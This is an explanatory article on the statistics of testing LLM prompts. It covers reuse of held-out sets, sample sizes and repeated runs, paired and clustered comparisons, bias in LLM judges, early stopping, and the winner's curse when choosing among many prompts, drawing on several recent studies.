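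Reading the new prompts wouldn't have shown whether they were better. The fact-checking prompt had grown from 564 characters to 3,183 and was full of sensible clinical advice, such as not treating a suspected diagnosis as a confirmed one. Fox and colleagues had decided in advance to save a new prompt as a finished file only if it won on the held-out set, and neither new prompt did. In an earlier attempt, under a looser rule, they had saved a prompt that wrongly flagged 2 of 22 sound notes during development and 21.9% of sound notes in new data.

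Ji's two prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right, one more than the starting prompt, so their development scores gave no basis for choosing between them. On the 120 held-out examples, they got 71 and 61 right. The better one was still 5 points ahead of the starting prompt on another 120 examples. But repeated runs of the starting prompt varied by about 3.3 points, and Ji had tried seven rewrites, so he calls the improvement promising but exploratory.

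### How a held-out set wears out

If the shop looks at the held-out results, edits the prompt and tests it on the same cases again, those cases start to influence the prompt. This happens even if nobody reads the outputs, because the shop can decide which edits to keep from the total score alone.

Running each case more times doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an edit raises the success rate by 10 points on half of all complaints and lowers it by 10 points on the other half, so its average effect is zero. A random held-out set of 100 complaints will rarely contain exactly 50 of each kind, so the edit will typically appear to help or hurt by about 1 point. That difference is real for those 100 complaints, so rerunning them will only confirm it. If the shop tries 20 such edits and keeps the ones that help on this set, it will keep about 10, with an average gain of 0.8 points each. If the effects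 simply add up, the final prompt will be about 8 points better on the held-out set but no better on new complaints.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) demonstrates this problem with a simple classifier. An analyst uses the held-out data to choose which variables to include, then tests the finished classifier on the same data, and the score comes out too high. The paper proposes a "reusable holdout", which adds noise to the reported results so that each one reveals less about the particular cases. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) reports only whether an idea passed. The shop could do the same by fixing a pass mark in advance and having a colleague run the test and report only "pass" or "fail", though each answer would still reveal a little about the cases.

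Reusing a test set has sometimes done less damage in practice than the theory allows. Researchers have tested hundreds of image-recognition models on ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures. When others built new test sets for ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10, scores generally fell, but models that had done better on the old pictures also did better on the new ones. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) concludes from this work that overfitting through reuse was "limited to non-existent". *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) suggests that having many possible answers may be part of the reason.

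A set of 100 complaints with a pass or fail for each has neither of these protections. In the example above, testing on 50,000 complaints would have reduced the false gain from 8 points to about 0.4. After the shop uses a held-out set to revise a prompt, it should treat those complaints as development cases and hold out new ones for the next test. The shop receives about 1,000 complaints a day, so most of the work is writing down the correct answers.

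## How many test cases and how many runs

The shop has two prompts, a scoring rule and a held-out set, but it still has to decide how many complaints to test and how many times to run each prompt on each complaint. Both numbers depend mainly on how small a gain it wants to detect.

### One prompt, one task

If the shop runs one complaint through one prompt n times and a share p of the summaries pass, the standard error is

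SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is roughly how far the observed share of passes tends to fall from the prompt's true success rate. It is 14.5 percentage points for 7 passes in 10 runs and 4.6 points for 70 in 100. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

The textbook 95% confidence interval is the observed pass rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 42% to 98% for 7 passes in 10. If many people repeated the test and each computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate. But the method assumes the average of the results follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation for ten runs. If all ten pass, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if the prompt could never fail.

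Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated data with known success rates. Even with 100 results, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval for small samples:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

This gives 40% to 89% for 7 passes in 10, and 72% to 100% for 10 in 10. A Bayesian interval works about as well. It starts by treating every success rate as equally likely and then updates on the results, which gives 39% to 89% for 7 in 10. The free software library SciPy can calculate both.

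*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also chose the Wilson interval for pass/fail scores, after simulating tests with 15 to 100 cases. It advises against the bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the results many times to see how much their average varies. In the simulations, bootstrap intervals for small tests were nearly always too narrow. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the textbook formula, but for tests with many questions, so the disagreement is mostly about small tests.

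### Two prompts, one task

To plan a comparison, the shop has to choose how often it is willing to be wrong. By convention, a test should find a difference only 5% of the time if the edit does nothing (the significance level), and 80% of the time if the edit has the effect the shop is looking for (the power). If the success rates are p₁ and p₂, with average p̄, the number of runs needed for each prompt is about

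n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5%, and the 0.84 to a power of 80%. With these values, detecting a rise in success rate from 30% to 50% takes about 93 runs of each prompt, and detecting a rise from 70% to 75% takes about 1,250.

In about a quarter of tests with only ten runs per prompt, a prompt that works 50% of the time will do no better than one that works 30% of the time.

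### Two prompts, many cases

The shop needs many different complaints to learn how well the prompts handle complaints in general. It should score both prompts on the same complaints, which is called a paired comparison.

Say the shop runs each prompt once on 100 complaints. The starting prompt passes on 60 and the new one on 68, a gain of 8 points. The result improves on 14 complaints, gets worse on 6 and stays the same on 80.

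The 80 ties don't favour either prompt. If the edit did nothing, each of the other 20 complaints would be equally likely to get better or worse, like a coin toss. Twenty tosses split 14 to 6 or more unevenly, in either direction, 11.5% of the time. This calculation is an exact sign test, with p = 0.115. By the usual 5% standard, the shop hasn't shown that the new prompt is better.

The same 8-point gain can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many results changed.

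| Improved | Worsened | Gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 8 points | 0.008 |
| 14 | 6 | 8 points | 0.115 |
| 30 | 22 | 8 points | 0.33 |

Arawjo recommends the McNemar mid-p test, a slightly less strict version of the sign test, which gives a p-value of 0.078 for the 14–6 split. For the size of the gain, he recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which here runs from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 17. The interval is more useful than the p-value because it shows that the new prompt could be much better or no better.

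Pairing helps because some complaints are hard for both prompts. In the example, the standard error of the gain is 4.4 points. It would have been 6.8 points if the shop had tested the prompts on two separate sets of 100 complaints, because one set might have been easier than the other. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared 40 pairs of language models from a public leaderboard and found that an unpaired test would typically need 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one.

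Detecting a small gain still takes many test cases. In one of Kotawala's examples, distinguishing 60% from 65% takes 1,028 paired cases if the two sets of results have a correlation of 0.3. Three common sources for such calculations, including the program G*Power, give a figure for unpaired tests, which users may try to adjust for pairing themselves. The obvious adjustment gives 515 cases, about half the number needed.

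### More cases or more runs

The measured gain can be wrong for two reasons. The shop may have picked complaints on which the edit happens to help more than usual, or the new prompt may have had lucky runs. With n complaints and K runs of each prompt on each complaint, the variance of the measured gain is

Var = (t² + 2s²/K) / n

Here t is the standard deviation of the edit's true effect across complaints. If the edit raised every complaint's success rate by exactly 5 points, t would be zero. The term s² is the average variance of a single run on one complaint. It would be 0.1 if 40% of complaints passed half the time and the rest always gave the same result. The 2 is there because both prompts' results vary from run to run.

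The table below shows the effect of extra runs when t = 0.2, s² = 0.1 and there are 100 complaints. The last column is 2.8 standard errors, the gain a test would detect 80% of the time.

| Runs per prompt on each complaint | Standard error | Detectable gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 13.7 points |
| 2 | 3.7 points | 10.5 points |
| 5 | 2.8 points | 7.9 points |
| 10 | 2.4 points | 6.9 points |
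| Unlimited | 2.0 points | 5.6 points |

Going from one run to ten on the same 100 complaints halves the standard error, but getting it below 2.0 points requires more complaints, however many runs are added. One run of each prompt on 1,000 complaints would give a standard error of 1.5 points, using the same number of outputs, 2,000, as ten runs on 100.

The formula is a simple case of one in Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. In Miller's example with 198 questions, using ten runs instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5. Miller's sample-size formula is for paired comparisons, although Kotawala describes it as unpaired.

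Researchers seem to disagree about how much repeated runs help. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. They calculated that unlimited runs would narrow the confidence interval for a typical model's score by only 14%, and by 23% at most. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five.

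Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found much larger benefits. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, luck in the runs usually affected the results more than the choice of questions did. On the 164 programming problems that Chen and colleagues gave Codex, an unpaired comparison with one run typically needs a difference of 11 points to reach p < 0.05. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

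These results are compatible. Zhou and colleagues measured the uncertainty in a single model's score, which depends heavily on whether the test happens to contain hard problems. In Wang's paired comparisons, much of the variation in difficulty cancels out, so random variation between runs accounts for more of the remaining uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues also used a temperature of 0.3, at which outputs vary less than at the usual settings.

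Extra runs may be more useful for comparing two prompts than for comparing two models, because two prompts for the same model may have more in common, but this depends on the edit. An edit that helps in some cases and hurts in others, as replacing "Please" with "I order you" did in Meincke and colleagues' test, has a large t, so the shop would need more complaints to measure its average effect.

### Choosing the number of runs

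New complaints are the better buy if they cost nothing, but someone has to write down the correct answer for each one. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of runs from the two costs. Adapted to a comparison of two prompts, their formula is

K = (s / t) × √(c / g)

where c is the cost of preparing a complaint and g is the cost of one run. With the values above, s/t is 1.58. If preparing a complaint costs as much as ten runs, the shop should run each prompt five times on each complaint. If it costs the same as one run, once or twice is enough.

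The shop can estimate t and s from a small pilot on its development complaints, with two or three runs of each prompt. One run of each isn't enough, because it can't show how a prompt's results vary on the same complaint. If the shop doesn't run a pilot, it can use Wang's rule of thumb for single runs. In many tests, the standard error of a paired difference was about the same as that of one score, √(p(1 − p)/n). For a success rate of 60% and 100 complaints, that is 4.9 percentage points.

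Lowering the temperature isn't a substitute for more runs, even on models that allow it. Miller gives an example with true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0% and 100%. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets half of the questions right every time and the other half wrong every time. The variance of a single run on a random question is 1/4 at both the original temperature and temperature 0. Averaging over many runs can reduce it to 1/12 at the original temperature but has no effect at temperature 0.

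Ten runs on 100 complaints are also not the same as one run on 1,000 complaints, because runs on the same complaint tend to agree. A calculator that treats them as independent will give the wrong interval. When Zhou and colleagues pooled all the runs this way, the interval was about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and about twice as wide as it should have been for the same 99 problems, where only random variation between runs matters. The shop should average each prompt's runs on each complaint, take the difference between the two averages, and calculate the standard error from those 100 differences.

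An A/A test can mislead in a similar way, because t is zero when the two prompts are identical. With one run per complaint, its standard error would be 4.5 points, close to the real comparison's 4.9, but with ten runs it would be 1.4, compared with 2.4 for the real comparison. Someone who used the 1.4 to judge an edit would be too confident that the edit will help with new complaints.

### Related cases

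If 100 complaints come from ten faulty products, with ten complaints about each, they contain less information than 100 unrelated ones. Statisticians call such groups of related cases clusters. With m cases per cluster, the variance grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ measures how similar the results are within a cluster, from 0 for no more alike than any others to 1 for identical. For two prompts, the results that count are the differences in score. If ρ is 0.3, ten complaints per product multiply the variance by 3.7, so the 100 complaints are worth about 27 unrelated ones.

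*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) used school mathematics problems made from templates by changing details such as the numbers. When each sample had 100 problems from 100 templates, a model's score varied between samples with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When the 100 problems came from ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Ordinary 95% intervals were just as narrow with ten templates, and contained the true score only 51% of the time.

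The effect depends on the kind of group. Qiu also looked at SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects. Tasks from the same project had much less in common there. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 randomly chosen tasks.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for the similarity within groups. On one reading test, where many questions shared a passage, they were three times as large as ordinary standard errors. Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are only a few groups. A test with two products, for example, provides very little information about how products differ. The safest remedy is to collect complaints about more products. A simple check is to average the gain for each product and apply the sign test to those averages.

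### When a model does the scoring

Adding test cases reduces the effect of luck but not a judge's bias. If a language model scores the summaries and rates longer ones slightly higher than they deserve, a test with 10,000 complaints will show a clear advantage for the longer summaries, even if they are no better.

Researchers often check such a judge by measuring its agreement with people on a sample, and then analyse its scores as if people had given them. Arawjo simulated this and found that high agreement did not protect against false positives. For ratings from 1 to 5, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on several common measures, which researchers would call almost perfect. One likely reason is that a consistent judge adds little random error, so even a small bias stands out.

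Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses a person's scores on a random sample to correct the judge's. Suppose the new prompt is 6 points ahead by the judge's scores on 1,000 complaints. A person also scores a random 100 of them, and on those the judge's gap is 5 points larger than the person's. The basic version subtracts those 5 points, leaving a gain of 1 point, with an interval that includes the uncertainty in the correction. With a reasonably good judge, this is as precise as having about 1.5 times as many human scores. His free software, evalstats, does the calculation but requires at least 15 human scores and 50 cases.

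### Stopping when the result looks good

Checking the results as they come in and stopping when the new prompt is clearly ahead raises the risk of a false positive, because each check is another chance for luck to produce a significant result. Miller (2010) warned people who compare versions of a website against this in *How Not To Run an A/B Test*. If the shop plans to test 1,000 complaints, checks after every 200 and stops as soon as p is below 0.05, it will find a significant difference in about 14% of tests of edits that have no effect. With 20 checks, the figure is about 25%.

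The shop can fix the number of complaints in advance or use a method that accounts for repeated looks at the results. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) recommends group sequential testing, which comes from clinical trials. The shop decides beforehand how many looks it will take and applies a stricter standard than usual at each one. With five looks, one common version requires p to be below about 0.016 each time. For the same power, the maximum size of the test has to be about 23% larger than with a fixed number of complaints, but a large gain will usually end the test early.

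Another approach is to stop testing when the estimate is precise enough, whichever prompt is ahead. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested this at the UK AI Security Institute on single scores, with about 200 questions and ten runs of each. Stopping early would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs and changed the score by an average of 0.6 points.

Stopping once the confidence interval is narrow enough is safer than stopping as soon as the new prompt is ahead. But intervals for a success rate are narrower near 0% and 100%, so a lucky streak can still end the test too soon. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an ordinary confidence interval may not be valid when the results determine when to stop. It proposes confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often someone checks the results.

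### Detectable and worthwhile gains

With enough complaints, the shop could detect a gain of 0.1 points. Arviv and colleagues note that a gain that small may not justify replacing a model, even if it is statistically significant. The same applies to prompts. At 1,000 complaints a day, 0.1 points is one more good summary a day, which may not justify the cost of a longer prompt.

So the shop should decide before the test on the smallest gain worth having. If that is 3 points and the interval runs from 0.2 to 1.0, the edit helps but isn't worth adopting. If the interval runs from −1 to 2, the edit may or may not help, but any gain is probably too small to matter. An interval from −1 to 17, as in the example with 100 complaints, doesn't show whether the edit is worth adopting.

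The shop can sometimes act without reaching p < 0.05. If the two prompts cost the same and the shop can easily switch back, choosing the one that scored 8 points higher is a sensible bet. The shop needs stronger evidence to tell other people that the new prompt is better.

The table below gives the approximate effort needed for 80% power at the 5% significance level. The second column assumes a single task on which the starting prompt succeeds half the time. The last two assume unrelated complaints, with t = 0.2 and s² = 0.1 as before. Running each complaint ten times instead of once requires far fewer complaints but 2.5 times as many outputs. The figures assume one new prompt, and testing several requires a correction. The shop should use at least 15 complaints even where the formula gives fewer.

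| Gain sought | One task: runs of each prompt | Complaints needed, one run of each prompt | Complaints needed, ten runs of each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 93 | 50 | 12 |
| 10 points | 390 | 190 | 50 |
| 5 points | 1,560 | 750 | 190 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 4,700 | 1,200 |

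## Choosing the best of many prompts

The sample sizes above are for testing one new prompt. People usually write several and keep the one with the highest score. This is a reasonable way to choose a prompt, but the highest score tends to overstate how good that prompt is. Suppose the shop tries 20 prompts on the same 50 complaints, and all 20 have a true success rate of 70%. The standard error of each score is 6.5 points, so a few prompts will score around 60% and a few around 80%. If their errors were independent, the best score would be about 82% on average, 12 points above the success rate the shop's customers would get.

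### The winner's curse

This effect, the winner's curse, gets its name from auctions. The bidder who most overestimates a prize tends to win it, and so tends to pay too much. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the average winning bid was $10.01. It also reports that bidders made some profit when there were three or four of them, but a loss when there were six or seven. Similarly, the curse gets worse as the number of candidate prompts grows. The table shows how far the best score would exceed the true success rate, on average, if every prompt had a true rate of 70% and the errors were independent.

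| Prompts tried | 50 test cases | 200 test cases | 1,000 test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 points | 3.8 points | 1.7 points |
| 20 | 12.1 points | 6.1 points | 2.7 points |
| 100 | 16.3 points | 8.1 points | 3.6 points |

Prompts tested on the same complaints don't have independent errors. If the 50 complaints happen to be easy, every prompt scores higher, including the starting prompt, so this shared luck doesn't help any one of them win. If any two prompts' scores had a correlation of 0.5, the best of the 20 would average 79% instead of 82%. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and found that the rewrites shared about half of the chance variation in their measured gains.

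Some of the 20 prompts will usually be better than others, which makes the curse milder. If both the true rates and the luck follow bell curves, Hu and Tang's formula for the average overstatement comes to

overstatement = κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the prompts' true success rates, and e is the standard deviation of the luck they don't share. κ is how far the best of N draws from a bell curve lies above the mean on average, in standard deviations. It is 1.03 for 4 prompts, 1.77 for 16 and 1.87 for 20.

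If the prompts are equally good, s is zero and the overstatement is κe, which is 12 points in the example. If the true rates instead varied around 70% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best-scoring prompt would score 85% on average, and its true rate would average just under 76%. Choosing it would still be a good decision, but nearly two-thirds of its 15-point lead over the average prompt would be luck. In Hu and Tang's experiments, when the winner was chosen using only 16 test cases, between 1% and 51% of its lead over the other rewrites was real, depending on the model and task.

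### Calculating the chance baseline

The shop can work out how large a gain luck would give its best prompt. This is the chance baseline: the gain that the best of N prompts would show on average if none were better than the starting prompt. The calculation needs no new runs, but the shop must have kept every prompt's result on every complaint. It uses a paired bootstrap:

1. For each new prompt, calculate its gain over the starting prompt on the 50 complaints.
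2. Draw 50 complaints at random from the same 50, putting each one back before the next draw. Some complaints will appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Recalculate every prompt's gain on this sample.
4. Subtract each prompt's original gain from its new one. This step, called centring, leaves only the chance variation, as if every prompt's true gain were zero.
5. Record the largest of the N differences.
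6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 several thousand times and average the recorded numbers.

One repetition with three prompts might look like this.

| Prompt | Original gain | Gain in the new sample | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +6 | +4 |
| B | +8 | +6 | −2 |
| C | +4 | 0 | −4 |

The shop records 4 points for this repetition, although prompt A came last in the real test. If the recorded numbers average 5 points, the chance baseline is 5, and prompt B's gain of 8 is above it. But if 12% of the recorded numbers are 8 or more, luck could still easily explain the gain. Using the same sample for all the prompts preserves the similarities between them. Using a separate sample for each prompt would treat their luck as independent, which would usually make the baseline too high.

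The 12% is the p-value of the Reality Check, a test the economist Halbert White introduced for a similar problem. Researchers who study economic data over time usually have only one history, so they try many models on the same data. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, warned that a good result from reused data may be due to chance rather than to merit in the method.

The N prompts have to include every prompt the shop scored on these complaints, not just the finalists. Leaving out 15 failures would make the best of 20 look like the best of 5. But including many hopeless prompts whose scores vary a lot raises the baseline and makes the test too likely to miss a real improvement, because centring treats each of them as if it might be as good as the starting prompt.

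The test also assumes that nobody wrote the prompts to suit these particular complaints. A prompt has an advantage on failures it was written to fix, and the baseline doesn't account for this, so passing the Reality Check with a development score isn't convincing, although failing it is. The baseline also tends to be too low on very small test sets, because the bootstrap tends to understate the variation there, as Arawjo found for confidence intervals.

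### Holm's correction

The Reality Check tests whether the best prompt beats the starting prompt. To find out which of the other prompts also beat the starting prompt, the shop needs a p-value for each one and a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, if it tested 20 useless prompts independently at the usual 5% level, it would have a 64% chance of at least one false positive.

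*A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) gives a method that keeps that chance at 5% or less, no matter how many of the prompts are useless. The shop sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With N prompts, it compares the smallest with 0.05/N, the next with 0.05/(N − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is above its threshold. Suppose four prompts have these p-values.

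| p-value | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0125 | Significant |
| 0.015 | 0.0167 | Significant |
| 0.030 | 0.025 | Not significant, so stop |
| 0.200 | – | Not significant |

Without the correction, the third prompt would have counted as an improvement. With 20 prompts, the best one counts as an improvement only if its p-value is 0.0025 or less. A prompt that did better on eight complaints and worse on none has a p-value of 0.008, which is strong evidence if it was the only prompt tested, but not if it was the best of 20. To count as an improvement then, it would have to do better on ten complaints and worse on none.

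Holm's correction needs only the p-values, so the shop can do it by hand, but it doesn't account for how similar the prompts are. It is as strict with 20 slight variations on one prompt as with 20 unrelated prompts, even though the variations provide fewer separate chances for a lucky result. The bootstrap takes the similarity into account.

### A best prompt that didn't beat chance

Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, applied both methods to prompts for classifying text with Google's Gemma 3 12B. Most came from programs that write and test prompts, using separate data. The rest were 11 versions of the starting prompt, each with one line changed to make the model more or less strict when it was unsure.

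There were three tasks. In CivilComments, the model classified online comments as toxic or not. Most comments mentioned at least one of eight identities, such as a religion or race, and these identities served as the groups. In MultiNLI, the model classified pairs of sentences by whether one contradicted the other, and the texts came from ten genres. The third task was to detect toxic comments in six languages.

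People who use such tests often want a prompt that works for every group, so they report the worst-group gain. Marchenko and Somov calculated each prompt's accuracy for each group, giving toxic and harmless comments equal weight. A prompt's score was its lowest accuracy for any group, and its gain was that score minus the starting prompt's score. The noise ceiling in the table is the gain that the best prompt would exceed by chance only 5% of the time.

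| Task | Prompts | Best gain | Chance baseline | Noise ceiling | Reality Check p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 36 | 1.9 points | 2.7 points | 5.0 points | 0.74 |
| MultiNLI | 33 | 3.8 points | 1.4 points | 3.0 points | 0.014 |
| Toxicity in six languages | 20 | 3.4 points | 1.9 points | 4.4 points | 0.13 |

On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts gained 1.9 points, less than luck alone would give it on average, though a gain of that size on more than 3,500 comments would have sounded respectable. On MultiNLI, the best gain was nearly three times what luck would give on average. Its p-value of 0.014 would pass Holm's first threshold of 0.0167, even after correcting for testing three tasks.

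Most of the prompts for CivilComments clearly made the model more or less ready to call a comment toxic, so it got more of one kind of comment right and fewer of the other. On the whole test, not split into groups, none of the 36 prompts significantly improved the balance between the two, and five significantly worsened it. Looking only at the toxic comments could have made some of the prompts seem like impressive improvements.

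A further check shows the winner's curse directly. On the task with six languages, Marchenko and Somov tested whether the automatic programs had discarded better prompts than the ones they returned. When they picked the best prompt from each run and scored it on the same test data, it beat the returned one by 2.1 points on average. When they picked it on one half of the data and scored it on the other, it averaged 0.1 points lower than the returned one.

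### When the worst group changes

Luck affects the worst-group measure twice, because it takes the lowest score among several groups and then the best result among many prompts. Each group contains only part of the test, so its score is noisier than the score on the whole test. On all three tasks, the chance baseline for the worst-group gain was about three times the baseline for the whole-test gain.

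The measure can also hide an improvement. In the test with six languages, the starting prompt did worst on Amharic. One new prompt raised accuracy on Amharic from 72.1% to 78.2%, but accuracy on German fell from 77.7% to 74.5%, making German the worst language. Worst-group accuracy therefore rose by only 2.4 points, which wasn't significant, although the 6.1-point gain on Amharic was. The fall on German could have been due to chance.

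The new prompt did more than make the model flag more comments. It caught 85% of the toxic Amharic comments, up from 60%, but also wrongly flagged 29% of the harmless ones, up from 16%. A one-line edit telling the model to flag comments when unsure produced about as many false alarms but caught only 76% of the toxic comments. This edit served as a control, showing how much of the gain a much simpler change could produce.

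More groups make real gains harder to detect. Marchenko and Somov kept the same prompts and MultiNLI answers but sorted the examples into random groups. When all the examples were in one group, 17 of the 22 automatically written prompts were significantly better than the starting prompt, but with ten groups, typically none was. If the shop wants a prompt that works for every product, it should name the product it is most worried about before the test, then report the gain for that product as well as for the worst one.

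### A gain on one model may be a loss on another

Four prompts in the study significantly improved accuracy on the group that started out worst. Marchenko and Somov ran these prompts unchanged on two other models, which were about as accurate as Gemma with the starting prompt. The table shows the change in accuracy on that group, in points.

| Prompt | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o mini | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
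| Toxicity (Amharic), first prompt | +6.1 | −3.4 | −2.0 |
| Toxicity (Amharic), second prompt | +5.5 | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| MultiNLI (articles about language), first prompt | +3.2 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| MultiNLI (articles about language), second prompt | +3.8 | −2.4 | 0.0 |

None of the gains carried over. Both MultiNLI prompts caused significant losses on GPT-4o mini, and the first also did on Qwen3-235B. The winner's curse alone can't explain these losses, because a gain that was only luck should shrink towards zero on a new test. The prompts had probably corrected mistakes that Gemma made and the other models didn't. The DALL-E 3 prompts that gave no advantage on DALL-E 2 are a similar case.

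Four prompts on two tasks are too few to show how often this happens. But the check cost less than $2.50 per task for each extra model, so anyone who recommends a prompt to users of other models has little excuse for skipping it. The shop needs to run it only when it switches models.

Marchenko and Somov recommend seven checks, four of which concern groups. The other three, which apply to any prompt, are to compare the best gain with the chance baseline for the number of prompts tried, to look at accuracy on the whole test, and to try a second model.

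They also found that the noise ceiling has to be estimated from the competing prompts. They had hoped to estimate it in advance from the one-line edits, but on the task with six languages this gave 3.1 points when the real ceiling was 4.4. With the lower estimate, the best gain of 3.4 points would have looked significant. The automatically written prompts changed about twice as many answers as the edits did, so chance could change their scores more.

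The rule for picking the winner also matters. On MultiNLI, Marchenko and Somov simulated many ways of choosing a prompt from the same pool. Without a length penalty, the chosen prompt was significantly better than the starting prompt 75% of the time on average. When they penalized every word beyond 300, the chosen prompt was never significantly better, because the best prompt was 554 words long. Teams that care about length should set the penalty before they see the scores.

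### Would the same prompt win again?

Repeating a choice of prompt with different test cases is a simple way to see how much luck affects it. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 prompts for school mathematics problems and 20 for the multiple-choice questions in MMLU. They tested the prompts on three small open-weight models, using five random subsets at each of three sizes (50, 100 and 200 cases).

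Even with 200 cases, the prompt that won most often came first in only 20% to 60% of the subsets. For one model on MMLU, five subsets produced five different winners. The full rankings were more stable. With Phi-3-mini on the mathematics problems, the rankings from different subsets had an average correlation of 0.91, but the most frequent winner still came first in only two of the five subsets. Bad prompts ranked low across the subsets, but which of the good prompts ranked first varied.

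With only five subsets, these percentages are rough. If all 20 prompts had been equally good and their luck independent, there would have been a 58% chance of five different winners and only about a 2% chance of one prompt winning three or more times. With 200 cases, one prompt did win that often in two of the six combinations of model and task, so some prompts were probably better than the rest.

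Du and colleagues describe the subsets as different "random seeds", but the seeds only determined the test cases. The models always took the most likely next token, so sampling added no variation. At normal sampling settings, the winner would probably change even more often.

If the winner keeps changing among three prompts because they are almost equally good, the shop loses little by picking any of them. But it shouldn't conclude that the winner's particular wording is the reason it won.

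Du and colleagues propose choosing prompts by a lower confidence bound instead of the average score:

bound = average score − z × (standard deviation / √K)

The standard deviation measures how much the prompt's scores vary across K subsets, and they set z to 1. A prompt that averages 72% but varies a lot can rank below one that consistently scores 71%. They tested the rule by choosing a prompt on four subsets and scoring it on the fifth.

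In 18 combinations of model, task and subset size, the rule did better than the plain average six times, worse four times and the same eight times. The largest improvement was from 22.8% to 31.2%, for Qwen on the mathematics problems with 50 cases. With 100 cases, the rule lowered the same model's score by 2 points. Du and colleagues write that the rule consistently matched or improved on the average for mathematics, but their results include two exceptions.

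The standard deviation comes from only four subsets, so its value is largely due to luck. It also includes variation from some subsets being harder than others, which affects all the prompts. Calculating the bound on each prompt's gain over the starting prompt would remove much of that shared variation.

### Testing the whole selection procedure

The shop could measure how well its way of choosing prompts works instead of how good the winning prompt is. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called SIREN. It starts after the search for prompts has ended with a fixed shortlist, and it uses test cases that played no part in the search.

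SIREN randomly splits the test cases in half. It scores every shortlisted prompt on the first half and uses the softmax function to turn the scores into weights, so that higher-scoring prompts get more weight. It then takes the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the second half. Because the weights and the averaged scores come from different test cases, a prompt's luck on the first half doesn't inflate its score on the second. SIREN repeats this with ten random splits and averages the results. The confidence interval accounts for luck in both the weights and the scores.

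In a simulation with 50 equally good candidates and 500 test cases, the winner's score was 4.3 points too high on average. Its ordinary 95% confidence interval contained the true rate only 49% of the time. The interval was wide enough but centred too high. Intervals centred on SIREN's estimate contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

Xu and colleagues then tested SIREN on real prompts. They used mathematics and law questions, 11 open-weight models, two search methods and four search budgets, which made 176 combinations. In their main results, the winner's score was too high by an average of 1.85 points, while SIREN's typical error was only 0.24.

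The "true" value in these figures is the performance of the weighted mix, not the success rate of the winning prompt, and at the setting used, the weights are almost equal. Suppose nine prompts have a success rate of 70% and the tenth has 80%. The tenth gets a weight of 10.9%, and the mix scores 71.1%. A correct report that the best prompt succeeds 80% of the time would count as 8.9 points too high. Part of the 1.85 points is therefore the real difference between the best prompt and an average one.

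In an appendix, Xu and colleagues compared the methods more fairly, judging each by how well its own selection performed on fresh data. They included two simpler methods, which pick a single winner on one half of the cases and report its score on the other half. The last column shows how often each method correctly indicated whether the search had improved on the default prompt.

| Method | Average error | Typical size of error | Right about improvement |
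|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's own score | +0.22 points | 0.22 points | 165 of 176 |
| One split, one winner | −0.66 points | 1.28 points | 126 of 176 |
| Ten splits, averaged | −0.44 points | 0.56 points | 148 of 176 |
| SIREN | −0.05 points | 0.24 points | 165 of 176 |

By this standard, SIREN has less bias than the winner's own score, but the two are about equally accurate. The 0.22 points are probably an underestimate of the winner's curse, though. The fresh data were simulated by redrawing questions from the same results and treating each prompt's observed score as its true score, so any luck in those scores wasn't counted. The test sets were also large, with about 1,000 questions for law, so luck affected the scores less than it would with 50 complaints.

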